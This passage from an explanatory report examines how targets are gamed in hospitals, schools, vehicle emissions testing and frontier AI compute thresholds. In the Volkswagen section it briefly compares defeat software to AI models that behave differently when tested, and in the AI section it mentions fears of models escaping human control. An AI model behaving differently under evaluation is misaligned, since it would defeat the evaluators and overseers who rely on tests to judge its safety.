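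Propper and colleagues suspect that the suspensions and removals mostly reflected better administration of the lists, or were too few to matter. But they acknowledge that their measures of quality cover only people who received treatment. The measures therefore omit anyone a hospital dropped from its list and never treated. They would also miss the eye patients who lost their vision, because the study judged quality mainly by deaths. The results are strong evidence against widespread harm from the targets, but much weaker evidence about serious harm to small groups.

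### The four-hour target and deaths

The target for emergency departments is harder to evaluate because it covered every hospital in England and nobody kept systematic records of waiting times before it began. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated its effect from patients who left close to the four-hour mark. They used records of 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then, 95 per cent of patients had to go home, enter a ward or move to another hospital within four hours of arriving. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from the average patient.

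A graph of how many patients leave at each point after arrival is fairly smooth, except for a very large spike just before four hours. Gruber and colleagues assume that the target affected only waits between three hours and six hours 40 minutes. They fit a curve to the numbers outside this window and extend it across the gap to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. The number of extra patients just before four hours should then match the number missing just afterwards. By this method, the target shortened waits in the window by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for patients it moved from after the four-hour mark to before it.

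Estimating the effect on deaths takes another step, because the target also changed the mix of patients who left before four hours. It added people who would otherwise have stayed longer, and such people tend to be sicker. Suppose that 70 per cent of the patients who leave in the last hour before the limit would have left by then anyway, and that 2 per cent of them die within a month. The other 30 per cent would have stayed past the limit, and patients like them have a death rate of 5 per cent. If the target changed the mix but nobody's chance of survival, the death rate for the whole group should be

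0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.9%

If the actual rate is 2.5 per cent, the target has reduced deaths by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent. The inputs to this example are invented, but the reduction matches the one Gruber and colleagues found for deaths within 30 days. After a year, the reduction had shrunk to about 3 per cent of a higher baseline.

The 5 per cent figure is the weak point, because nobody can observe how the patients who left early would have fared if they had stayed. It must be estimated from patients who did stay past the limit, which works only if hospitals did not choose whom to rush according to how ill they were. Gruber and colleagues argue that staff had little chance to choose, because in a typical department only three or four patients are approaching the limit at any time, with about as many doctors on duty.

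Gruber and colleagues also repeated the calculation for characteristics that a target cannot change. It correctly showed no effect on patients' ages, but it did show that patients who left early had slightly worse medical histories than those who stayed. An error in that direction would make the target look less beneficial than it was. However, the method would exaggerate the benefit if some patients stayed beyond four hours because their condition was deteriorating in a way that neither age nor medical history predicts. The checks cannot rule this out, because the characteristics used to predict deaths explain only about 6 per cent of the variation.

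The target distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests, and the proportion of patients they admitted to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12 per cent. The extra admissions led to no significant increase in treatment on the wards, so doctors probably admitted many of these patients only to meet the waiting-time target. These admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent.

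Gruber and colleagues used two comparisons to test whether faster care or extra admissions had saved lives. The target shortened waits more for patients with the most severe diagnoses than for other patients but did not lead to more extra admissions among them, and their deaths fell more. When the wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions but shortened waits about as much as usual, and deaths fell about as much as usual. Both comparisons suggest that faster care saved lives. The reductions in deaths were also concentrated among conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment.

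The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research institute where two of the authors worked, estimated the benefit at around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost per year of life in line with what the NHS usually accepts. That estimate depends on the 5 per cent figure, so it shares that figure's uncertainty. Other evidence supports at least the direction of the effect. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) discusses an analysis of two years of complete English data, in which Jones and colleagues found that waits much longer than four hours increase deaths among admitted patients. Australia introduced its own four-hour rule, and Open Forum reports that a study of 16 hospitals there found less overcrowding but was inconclusive about deaths within 30 days.

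### Penalties for readmissions in the United States

In October 2012 Medicare, the American public insurer for people aged 65 and over, began penalising hospitals with above-average rates of readmission within 30 days after heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. It had announced the policy in 2010. The idea was that a quick return often means the hospital treated the patient badly or made poor arrangements for care at home. But a hospital can also reduce readmissions by turning away returning patients who need a bed.

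Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, looked for signs of this in 8.3 million hospital stays. They divided the years from 2005 to 2015 into four 30-month periods, two before Medicare announced the program, one between the announcement and the first penalties, and one after the penalties began. Deaths within 30 days of discharge were already rising among heart failure patients, and they rose faster after the announcement. They also rose faster among pneumonia patients. Most of the additional deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted, as would be expected if hospitals were turning people away. Deaths among heart attack patients fell after the announcement.

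Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, dispute the finding. They calculated monthly death rates from 2006 to 2014, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and tested whether the trend changed direction when the program was announced or when the penalties began. They found no significant change in deaths after discharge for any of the three conditions. Neither study compared these hospitals with others outside the program, so both could measure its effect only against earlier trends.

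| Change in deaths within 30 days of discharge (percentage points) | Before the program | After the announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, per 30-month period (Wadhera and colleagues) | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Heart failure, per month (Khera and colleagues) | +0.004 | +0.010 | +0.006 |
| Pneumonia, per 30-month period (Wadhera and colleagues) | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
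| Pneumonia, per month (Khera and colleagues) | +0.005 | −0.001 | +0.004 |

The two studies disagree less about heart failure than they seem to. In Khera and colleagues' data, deaths also rose faster after the announcement, but the change was small enough that it could be due to chance. Their margin of error includes an increase in the trend of up to 0.015 points a month, which would add 0.45 points to the death rate over 30 months. The studies do conflict on pneumonia, because there the margin of error includes an increase of at most about 0.06 points over the same period.

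Some of the rise in deaths after discharge may reflect a change in where patients died. If hospitals discharge dying patients sooner, perhaps to a hospice, deaths after discharge rise and deaths in hospital fall, even if no additional patients die. Wadhera and colleagues checked this by counting deaths within 45 days of the original admission, and found no significant increase relative to earlier trends. They concluded that it was unclear whether the program had caused the additional deaths after discharge. Khera and colleagues' unadjusted figures fit this explanation well for pneumonia, as the combined rate of deaths in hospital and in the following month stayed at about 13.2 per cent from 2006 to 2014. For heart failure, the combined rate rose from 12.7 to 13.6 per cent, though patients were also sicker by the end of the period. In *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White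 Patients 65 Years and Older*, Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues (2019) likewise found rising deaths among white heart failure patients and a stable trend for pneumonia.

Researchers also disagree about whether the program reduced readmissions. Medicare adjusts each hospital's readmission rate for how sick its patients are, using the diagnoses the hospital reports. Listing more diagnoses makes patients look sicker, which lowers the adjusted rate. PSQH's *Researchers Downgrade Impact of CMS’ Hospital Readmission Reductions Program* explains that hospitals could list no more than nine or ten diagnoses on a claim until January 2011, when Medicare began to accept up to 25. Hospitals soon listed more diagnoses, and adjusted readmission rates fell even where nothing had changed for patients.

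Ody and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, estimate that correcting for the change in the claim forms shrinks the fall in readmissions by 48 per cent. After also allowing for differences in earlier readmission rates, they could not distinguish the remaining fall from the decline in two control samples that the program did not target. They conclude that the program either had no effect or reduced readmissions throughout the health system by about half as much as people had thought. The change in the claim forms was a coincidence, not a trick by hospitals, but it misled people who judged the policy by the adjusted rate.

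Coding cannot explain the whole decline, however. Khera and colleagues report that raw readmission rates, which do not depend on diagnosis codes, also fell between 2006 and 2014, from 18.9 to 16.0 per cent for heart attacks and from 23.0 to 21.4 per cent for heart failure. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found that adjusted rates kept falling after 2014, well after the change in the forms. It had earlier concluded, in a report quoted on 3M's health care blog, that the program contributed to a significant decline in readmissions without materially increasing emergency visits.

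*Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality* (2023), an Australian study of heart failure, still describes an "ongoing debate" about whether such programs harm patients. The fall in readmissions was probably real but smaller than it appeared in Medicare's figures. Nobody has shown that the penalties killed patients. The possibility is still worth taking seriously for heart failure, but there is no sign of harm to heart attack patients.

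### Pupils near the pass mark in Chicago

American schools came under similar pressure. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if too few of their pupils reached national norms in reading. From 2002, the federal No Child Left Behind Act judged schools mainly by the share of pupils who scored "proficient". Under such a rule, a school gains nothing by raising the scores of pupils who will fail anyway or who are sure to pass.

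Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, tested whether Chicago's schools responded accordingly. They compared fifth-graders who took the tests after each reform with fifth-graders who had similar third-grade scores but took the same tests shortly before it, when little depended on the results. Under both reforms, pupils in the middle of the range did noticeably better in reading and mathematics than their earlier counterparts. The weakest pupils, roughly the bottom fifth, did no better, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed.

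The pass mark seems to have caused this pattern. Chicago's reform set different standards for different grades, and where the standard was lower, weaker pupils gained too. A school could therefore meet its target through real learning and still neglect the children the reformers most wanted to help.

Other gains were fraudulent. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers who had changed their pupils' answer sheets. They searched for classes whose scores jumped in one year and fell back the next, and in which many pupils gave the same unlikely string of answers, because cheating tends to leave both traces. From the classes that showed both, they estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year. The frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

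In the spring of 2002 the school district retested more than 100 classes under supervision, which allowed Jacob and Levitt to check their method. Scores fell sharply in the classes they had identified as likely cases of cheating. Scores held steady in classes that had made equally large gains without suspicious answers, and in classes chosen at random. The retest shows that the cheating was real and that most large gains remained when the test was given honestly.

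### Opposite effects in Texas

Higher test scores matter little unless pupils benefit from them later. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed Texas high school pupils of the 1990s into adulthood. The state rated each school mainly by the share of pupils who passed a tenth-grade exam. It applied the standard separately to each subject and to each large ethnic or low-income group, so a school could not offset one group's poor results with another's good ones. The pass rate needed to avoid the lowest rating, Low-Performing, rose by five percentage points a year.

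Deming and colleagues used pupils' eighth-grade scores, from before they entered high school, to predict each year group's pass rate. Because the standard was rising, a school might be comfortably above it with one year group and at risk of falling below it with the next. The researchers could therefore compare pupils at the same school who arrived when it was under different amounts of pressure.

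Pupils at schools that risked the lowest rating scored higher on the exam. They were later more likely to attend college and to complete a four-year degree, and at 25 they earned roughly 1 per cent more. Weak pupils benefited too. The earnings gain is modest for one person, but it came from a rule that was not based on college or earnings. This is some of the best evidence that a narrow target can improve the broader outcome it is meant to serve.

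Other schools were in no danger of the lowest rating but had a chance of a higher one, called Recognized. At these schools the pressure had no overall benefit, and low-scoring pupils did considerably worse, getting less education and earning less as adults. The schools classified more of their low-scoring pupils as needing special education, which exempted them from the exam and removed them from the pass rate. Both groups of schools faced the same exam under the same law, so the difference must come from how each could most easily reach the next rating.

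### What separates helpful targets from harmful ones

A target is safer when it measures something that helps cause the desired outcome. Treating a seriously ill patient sooner usually helps, even if the hospital does it only to meet a target. Preventing a readmission helps only if the patient did not need to come back. Readmissions are partly a result of bad care, and a hospital can reduce them without improving that care. Test scores lie somewhere in between, because they rise both when pupils learn more mathematics and when a teacher alters the answer sheets, but only the learning helps pupils later.

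The position of the cut-off determines who benefits. In English emergency departments, patients with the most severe diagnoses were the most likely to exceed the four-hour limit, so it pushed hospitals to speed up the cases where speed mattered most. A Texas school that risked the lowest rating needed its weaker pupils to pass, whereas Chicago's schools could do better by concentrating on pupils in the middle. The eight-minute ambulance target gave services no reason to hurry to anyone they could not reach in time. Bevan and Hood mention strong allegations that some services moved their depots from the countryside to towns, which would raise the percentage of calls reached on time but make rural patients wait longer.

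The effect of a target also depends heavily on who decides which cases to exclude. Nearly every target needs some exclusions, since it would be unfair to blame a hospital for the wait of a patient who is away on holiday. But in England the hospitals decided which patients to suspend, and in Texas the schools had a large say in which pupils needed special education, so both had an interest in excluding more people.

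Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits of the data and some randomness in when and how inspectors check. The retests in Chicago suggest this can work. Falsification is easier to detect because hospitals and schools have to falsify their results one patient or one class at a time, which leaves traces such as a spike in recorded times at eight minutes. An audit of past results is less likely to expose a product that its maker has built to behave well whenever someone tests it.

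## Vehicle emissions tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met legal pollution limits in the official test but greatly exceeded them on the road. Other gaps between test and road results were lawful, and one of the largest came from a mistaken assumption in the regulators' formula.

### How a driving cycle works

Regulators need a pollution figure for each car model before it goes on sale, and the figures must be comparable. They use a driving cycle, a schedule that fixes the car's speed for every second of the test. A technician drives the car on rollers that resist the wheels about as much as air and road would, following the schedule while instruments analyse the exhaust. The European Union (EU) long used the New European Driving Cycle, which lasted about 20 minutes at an average speed of 34 km/h.

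A lot of money depends on emissions test results. For pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, cars must meet a fixed limit to pass. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, manufacturers in the United States may sell only cars that have a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For carbon dioxide, the EU instead sets each manufacturer a target for the average emissions of its new cars. The fine is €95 for every gram per kilometre above the target, multiplied by the number of cars registered, according to LeRaffl (2026) in *Good on Paper*. A manufacturer that sells a million cars and misses its target by 5 grams per kilometre therefore owes €475 million.

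Because the test schedule is public and fixed, engineers know exactly which speeds and accelerations will be tested. A design change gets full credit for fuel it saves on the test rollers, even if it saves little on a motorway, and no credit for fuel it saves only on steep hills.

### Software that recognised the test

A car can easily detect an emissions test on rollers because its wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software in certain diesel cars that detected the test and switched the emissions controls fully on only while it lasted. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at 10 to 40 times the legal standard (Yacobucci, 2015). The EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September 2015. A week later, Yacobucci (2015) reported for the Congressional Research Service that Volkswagen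 had admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million cars.

More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, because the cars would have passed every time, like AI models that behave differently when tested. Unlike the hospitals that rewrote their records, the cars left no suspicious pattern in the official data.

### Lawful use of the tolerances

Most of the gap in fuel use did not require such software. Under the old European cycle, a manufacturer could measure a car's air and rolling resistance on a carefully prepared prototype. It could start the test with a full battery, so that the engine did less work to charge it, and then declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4 per cent below the measured one.

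The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, tracked the result for years by comparing official figures with the fuel that drivers used. Its *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), which drew on 1.3 million vehicles in eight countries, found that real carbon dioxide emissions from new cars exceeded the official figures by about 8 per cent in 2001 and by 39 per cent in 2017. Most of the growth came late, with the gap more than doubling between 2009 and 2015 to reach 42 per cent (ICCT, 2016). *From Laboratory to Road* (2017) put it at 42 per cent again for 2016, after which it levelled off.

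The gap between official and real-world emissions removed most of the apparent progress. Official emissions of new cars fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre between 2001 and 2017, a decline of 30 per cent. Adding the gap, which was 8 per cent in 2001 and 39 per cent in 2017, gives real emissions of about 184 and 165 grams, a decline of only 10 per cent. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising* likewise concludes that the gap cancelled two-thirds of the improvement on paper.

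Gaming accounts for only part of the gap between fuel use in the test and on the road. Rain, hills, side winds and hard acceleration all raise fuel use, and the old test included none of them. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the causes, estimates that margins in the certification procedure contributed 10 to 20 percentage points of a gap of about 40 per cent, or at most half. But hills and weather did not change between 2001 and 2017, so they cannot explain why the gap grew. The timing also suggests that regulation was a cause, because the EU adopted its carbon dioxide standards in 2009, just as the growth accelerated.

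### Who gains when carmakers game the ratings

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who benefits when firms game corrective policies*, find that car buyers often gain on balance from gaming, even though they pay for more fuel than the rating led them to expect. They built an economic model of the car market, used new data on the growth of gaming in the EU's carbon dioxide ratings, and simulated the market under many different assumptions.

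Car buyers can benefit from gaming because it is cheaper than real compliance, and competition passes some of the saving on to them. Suppose a strict standard requires technology that costs €1,000 per car and saves the buyer €600 in fuel, while gaming costs €100 and saves no fuel. If prices follow costs, the buyer of a gamed car pays €900 less for the car and €600 more for fuel, and is €300 better off. This result depends on the standard being strict. If the technology cost only €400, the buyer of a gamed car would pay €300 less for the car and €600 more for fuel, and be €300 worse off.

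A false rating can also lead people to buy the wrong car, but this harms only those who would otherwise have chosen a different one. In a research brief on an earlier version of the paper, Reynaert and Sallee report that, over a significant range of assumptions, this loss is at most about a tenth as large as the effect on prices.

These results cover only the effects on buyers. The policy was meant to reduce emissions, and carbon dioxide that gaming keeps out of the test results still enters the air. Reynaert and Sallee also find that such a policy roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming while its competitors stay honest. Buyers therefore have little reason to complain about gaming, and carmakers have a strong reason to copy one another, so a regulator cannot rely on the market to expose it.

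### A wrong assumption about plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid runs on a battery that the owner can charge from the grid, and on petrol or diesel when the battery is empty. Its official emissions depend on how the owner divides the driving between the two, which a laboratory cannot measure. The EU's rules therefore assume a share of electric driving, called the utility factor, and calculate

official CO₂ = *U* × *E* + (1 − *U*) × *P*

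Here *U* is the utility factor, the assumed share of distance driven on the battery, *E* is emissions while the car draws on its battery, and *P* is emissions once the battery is empty. The utility factor rises with the car's electric range, so a bigger battery improves the rating even if the owner never plugs the car in.

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records their total fuel use and distance. The ICCT report *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used readings from nearly 8 million cars to calculate how far real emissions exceed the official figures.

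| Year of registration | Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The gap has since widened. In *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) finds that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with an official figure of 24. Their road emissions were only 14 per cent lower than those of conventional cars. Official emissions were about 15 per cent lower than for 2023 models, while real emissions were 5 per cent higher.

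Most of the error comes from the utility factor, the assumed share of electric driving. Particle.news' *Plug-In Hybrids Emit Nearly Five Times Official Levels, Major EU Study Finds* cites an earlier T&E analysis in which the official formula assumed about 84 per cent electric driving, while the meters showed about 27 per cent. The official figure for 2023 models was 28 grams, which implies 175 grams with the battery empty if the cars emitted nothing on battery power. Replacing 84 per cent with 27 per cent gives 128 grams, close to the 138 that the meters recorded. On this rough calculation, the wrong share explains about nine-tenths of the gap between official and recorded emissions. The engine also sometimes runs during supposedly electric driving, which contributes to the rest.

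Carmakers could benefit without cheating. LeRaffl gives the EU-wide target for 2025 to 2029 as 93.6 grams of CO2 per kilometre, adjusted for each manufacturer. A company can meet it by selling one plug-in hybrid rated at 24 grams for every petrol car rated at 163. Given the gaps the meters show between rated and actual emissions, the two would average about 170 grams on the road. By giving plug-in hybrids low ratings, the formula also reduces the number of fully electric cars a company has to sell.

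### Lower carbon dioxide, more nitrogen oxides

Even an accurate carbon dioxide rating would have left out nitrogen oxides, an important pollutant. A diesel engine burns less fuel per kilometre than a similar petrol engine, so it emits less carbon dioxide. But it burns the fuel with excess air, which makes nitrogen oxides harder to remove from the exhaust. The equipment that removes them costs money and can increase fuel use.

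Most European governments taxed diesel fuel less than petrol, and some later taxed cars according to their official carbon dioxide emissions, which also favoured diesel. The EU's Euro 5 standard, which began to apply in 2009, let diesel cars emit 180 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, three times the limit for petrol cars. Diesel's share of new car sales in western Europe rose from less than a quarter in the mid-1990s to more than half by 2011. Climate policy was only part of the cause, since the tax advantage of diesel fuel predates it and began largely as a way to help road hauliers.

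The limits on nitrogen oxides tightened steadily over these years, but real emissions did not fall accordingly. T&E (2018) reports on more than 700,000 roadside measurements of exhaust from passing cars. Diesel cars built to each standard from Euro 2 to Euro 5 averaged between 1,000 and 1,150 milligrams per kilometre, which is about six times the limit for Euro 5 cars. TU Dresden (2025) notes that emissions from new generations of diesel cars even rose for a long time.

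The EU therefore had targets for both kinds of emission, but only one had much effect on the road. Buyers saved money on fuel and tax by choosing diesels, while manufacturers could meet the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory and largely ignore it elsewhere. In the multitask model, reducing nitrogen oxides on the road was an unmeasured task. ICCT's *A comparison of light-duty vehicle NOx emissions measured by remote sensing* (2019) attributes the particularly severe problem in Europe to ineffective enforcement as well as the large number of diesels.

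*Impact of excess NOx emissions from diesel cars on air quality, public health and eutrophication in Europe* (Jonson, Borken-Kleefeld et al., 2017) estimates that nitrogen oxides from diesel cars and vans caused about 10,000 early deaths a year in Europe. About half resulted from emissions above the legal limits. Stricter enforcement would not have prevented the other half, which resulted from emissions within the limits. The estimate is approximate because it relies on models of how the gases spread and form fine particles, and of how those particles affect health.

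### How much each remedy achieved

Road testing has worked best. Investigations by several national authorities showed that the Euro 5 and early Euro 6 rules had failed to ensure low emissions in real driving (ICCT, 2016). From 2017 the EU required new models to pass a test on the road as well as in the laboratory. A technician attaches portable instruments to the exhaust and drives in ordinary traffic. The exact sequence of speeds differs on every drive, so engineers cannot tune the car to it in advance.

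Diesels approved under the road test emit about 86 per cent less nitrogen oxide in traffic than the last Euro 6 diesels approved without it, and they generally meet the limit in road measurements. The test therefore closed nearly all of the gap for new cars, but it did not reduce emissions from cars already sold. T&E warns that owners are exporting many of these older cars to eastern Europe, and that the cars will eventually reach Africa and keep polluting for decades.

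The new laboratory cycle, which the EU phased in from 2017, was a partial success. It is longer and faster than the old one and allows fewer tricks. Díaz and colleagues summarise an ICCT series based on fuel records that German drivers post online. In that series, the gap for cars other than plug-in hybrids peaked at about 37 per cent in 2016. Under the new cycle it was about 8 per cent in 2018 and 14 per cent in 2022, so the cycle had closed almost four-fifths of the gap in 2018 but only about three-fifths in 2022. The on-board meters show a somewhat larger gap, probably because the online records leave out company cars. CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* reports that the gap in the European Commission's first meter data was about half as large as under the old cycle.

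A more accurate test does not by itself make cars cleaner. Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023 the real emissions of new cars fell by 15 per cent, while official emissions fell by 28 per cent. Nearly all of the real reduction came from sales of electric cars. Excluding electric cars, real emissions fell by 1 per cent and official emissions by 16 per cent.

The on-board meters allow regulators to correct for the gap, though they have not directly closed any of it. EU law requires the Commission to consider adjusting each manufacturer's results from 2030 if the gap grows. Díaz and colleagues recommend starting as early as 2027, by lowering the targets of manufacturers whose cars show a growing gap. Most readings so far have come from garages, with the owner's consent, so the data arrive late. Excluding electric cars, the readings covered about 42 per cent of cars registered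 in 2021 but only 13 per cent of those registered in 2023.

The latest EU standard, Euro 7, should speed this up by requiring cars to send their readings to the manufacturer wirelessly. The Portugal Brief's *From 29 November, Europe Starts Counting the Particles* (2026) explains that the standard has applied to new models since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars a year later. Euro 7 also sets the first limits on particles from brakes and tyres, which no exhaust test can detect and which electric cars produce too, and it requires a minimum level of battery durability. It is too early for data on its effects. A European Commission regulation leaves a gap in the monitoring by exempting fully electric cars until 2030.

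### What made correction possible

Regulators could correct these errors because someone had measured cars' emissions on the road, independently of the official test. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that American regulators discovered the software only after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, found high emissions from Volkswagen diesels in 2014. The researchers could detect these emissions without knowing how the cars passed the official test. Similarly, the ICCT could document the gap in fuel use because drivers record how much fuel they buy.

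Such measurements are possible because cars are easy to obtain once they are on sale. A researcher can hire one and drive it with instruments aboard, and a roadside sensor can measure thousands a day without anyone's permission. According to the European Commission, EU law now also requires national authorities to check the official carbon dioxide values of cars already in service. Researchers can also test cars in use to see whether a repair has worked. Roadside measurements in Britain showed that Volkswagen's changes to its affected 1.6-litre diesels had cut their nitrogen oxide emissions by 36 per cent.

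Regulators do not always act on good measurements. The EU lowered the assumed share of electric driving for plug-in hybrids in 2025, too late to affect the 2024 models in the latest road data. It planned to lower the share again on 29 November 2026, but the car industry asked the European Commission's president for a freeze in the letter *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026). The day before the change was due, the Commission proposed to postpone it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports the Commission's argument that the delay gives manufacturers time to invest and encourages longer ranges.

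A longer range reduces emissions only if owners charge their cars, and the 2024 data suggest that many do not. Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that the Commission intends to use road data to update the formula regularly from 2030. According to LeRaffl, a committee is due to vote on the freeze on 8 December 2026, and the member states or the European Parliament can still object.

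## Training compute as the trigger for frontier AI laws

Several governments now place special duties on companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Car regulators could correct a bad test after researchers measured cars on the road, but legislators who fear AI-assisted biological weapons, or models that escape human control, want safeguards in place before anyone outside the company uses a model. They have therefore made training compute the trigger for these duties, which apply once a training run exceeds a set number of operations.

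### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or number of users.

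The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

American states have set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Any company that trains a frontier model must publish basic information about it on release and report serious incidents. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework.

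The original definition of a frontier model in New York's RAISE Act required a compute cost of more than $100 million as well as 10²⁶ operations. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, if the larger one was a frontier model and the smaller one cost more than $5 million to train. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary from August 2026, reports that New York removed the $100 million requirement and the distillation provision in March 2026 and adopted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, use the same definition.

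| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, rebuttable | None | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the strictest duties | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the strictest duties | January 2027 |

The 10²⁶ threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. No model on the market had crossed it when Biden signed the order. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The commentary finds no strong technical basis for either number.

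### The case for counting compute

For a standard language model, a developer can estimate the compute for pretraining with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of text fragments, called tokens, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Meta could therefore have known which laws would apply before training began.

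A large training run is also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second if it runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed. At that rate, 30,000 chips would need more than three months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The owner of the data centre, the chip supplier and the electricity company would all know about the installation, and an auditor could compare the developer's figures with their records.

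At $2 an hour for each chip, the same run costs about $140 million, more than university laboratories and most start-ups can afford. These small developers can therefore tell that the law does not apply to them without hiring a lawyer or testing anything.

The most important argument for compute thresholds is that errors matter less when a threshold only triggers further scrutiny than when it decides whether a model is safe enough. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend compute as a way to identify models of potential concern, which regulators should then examine more closely. They do not think compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs. The Institute for Law and AI takes much the same view and treats a compute threshold as a first filter. If the filter catches a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary evaluation. This argument weakens as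 lawmakers attach heavier duties to the threshold, and it does little to address dangerous models that the filter misses.

### The same capability for less compute

Compute is a good guide to risk only if more of it reliably produces a more capable model. This relationship shifts over time because developers find better algorithms and data, which let them train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

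To measure this, one has to compare models that took different tests, since most tests become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical model that places both the models and the tests on a single scale. With such a scale, researchers can ask how much less compute a later model needed to reach the same level. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability requires 10²⁶ FLOP today, then after *t* years it will require

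10²⁶ / 6^*t*

The compute needed to train an equally capable model falls to 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and below 10²⁵ after a little over 15 months. A model that would once have exceeded California's threshold could then fall below even the threshold for the European presumption.

Other estimates differ widely:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
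|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | almost 9 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the lowest rate. The essay counts only improvements to the core learning algorithm and finds less than a tenfold gain since 2018, apart from the adoption of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The highest rate comes from the forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which looks at how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. The post leaves out many proprietary models because nobody has good estimates of their compute.

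A regulator should care more about the broader kind of progress, because a dangerous model built with little compute is just as dangerous whether the saving came from a better algorithm, cleaner data or copying a competitor. The lowest estimate is therefore the least relevant to a threshold, and even a rate well below sixfold would make a fixed threshold out of date within a few years.

How lawmakers should respond depends on which models they want to cover. If they want to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, they have to lower the threshold as efficiency improves. A threshold set at 10²⁶ in October 2023 would need to have fallen to about 5 × 10²³ three years later, where it would cover many ordinary models. A regulator might reasonably decide that models with those capabilities no longer need special attention, since they are now common.

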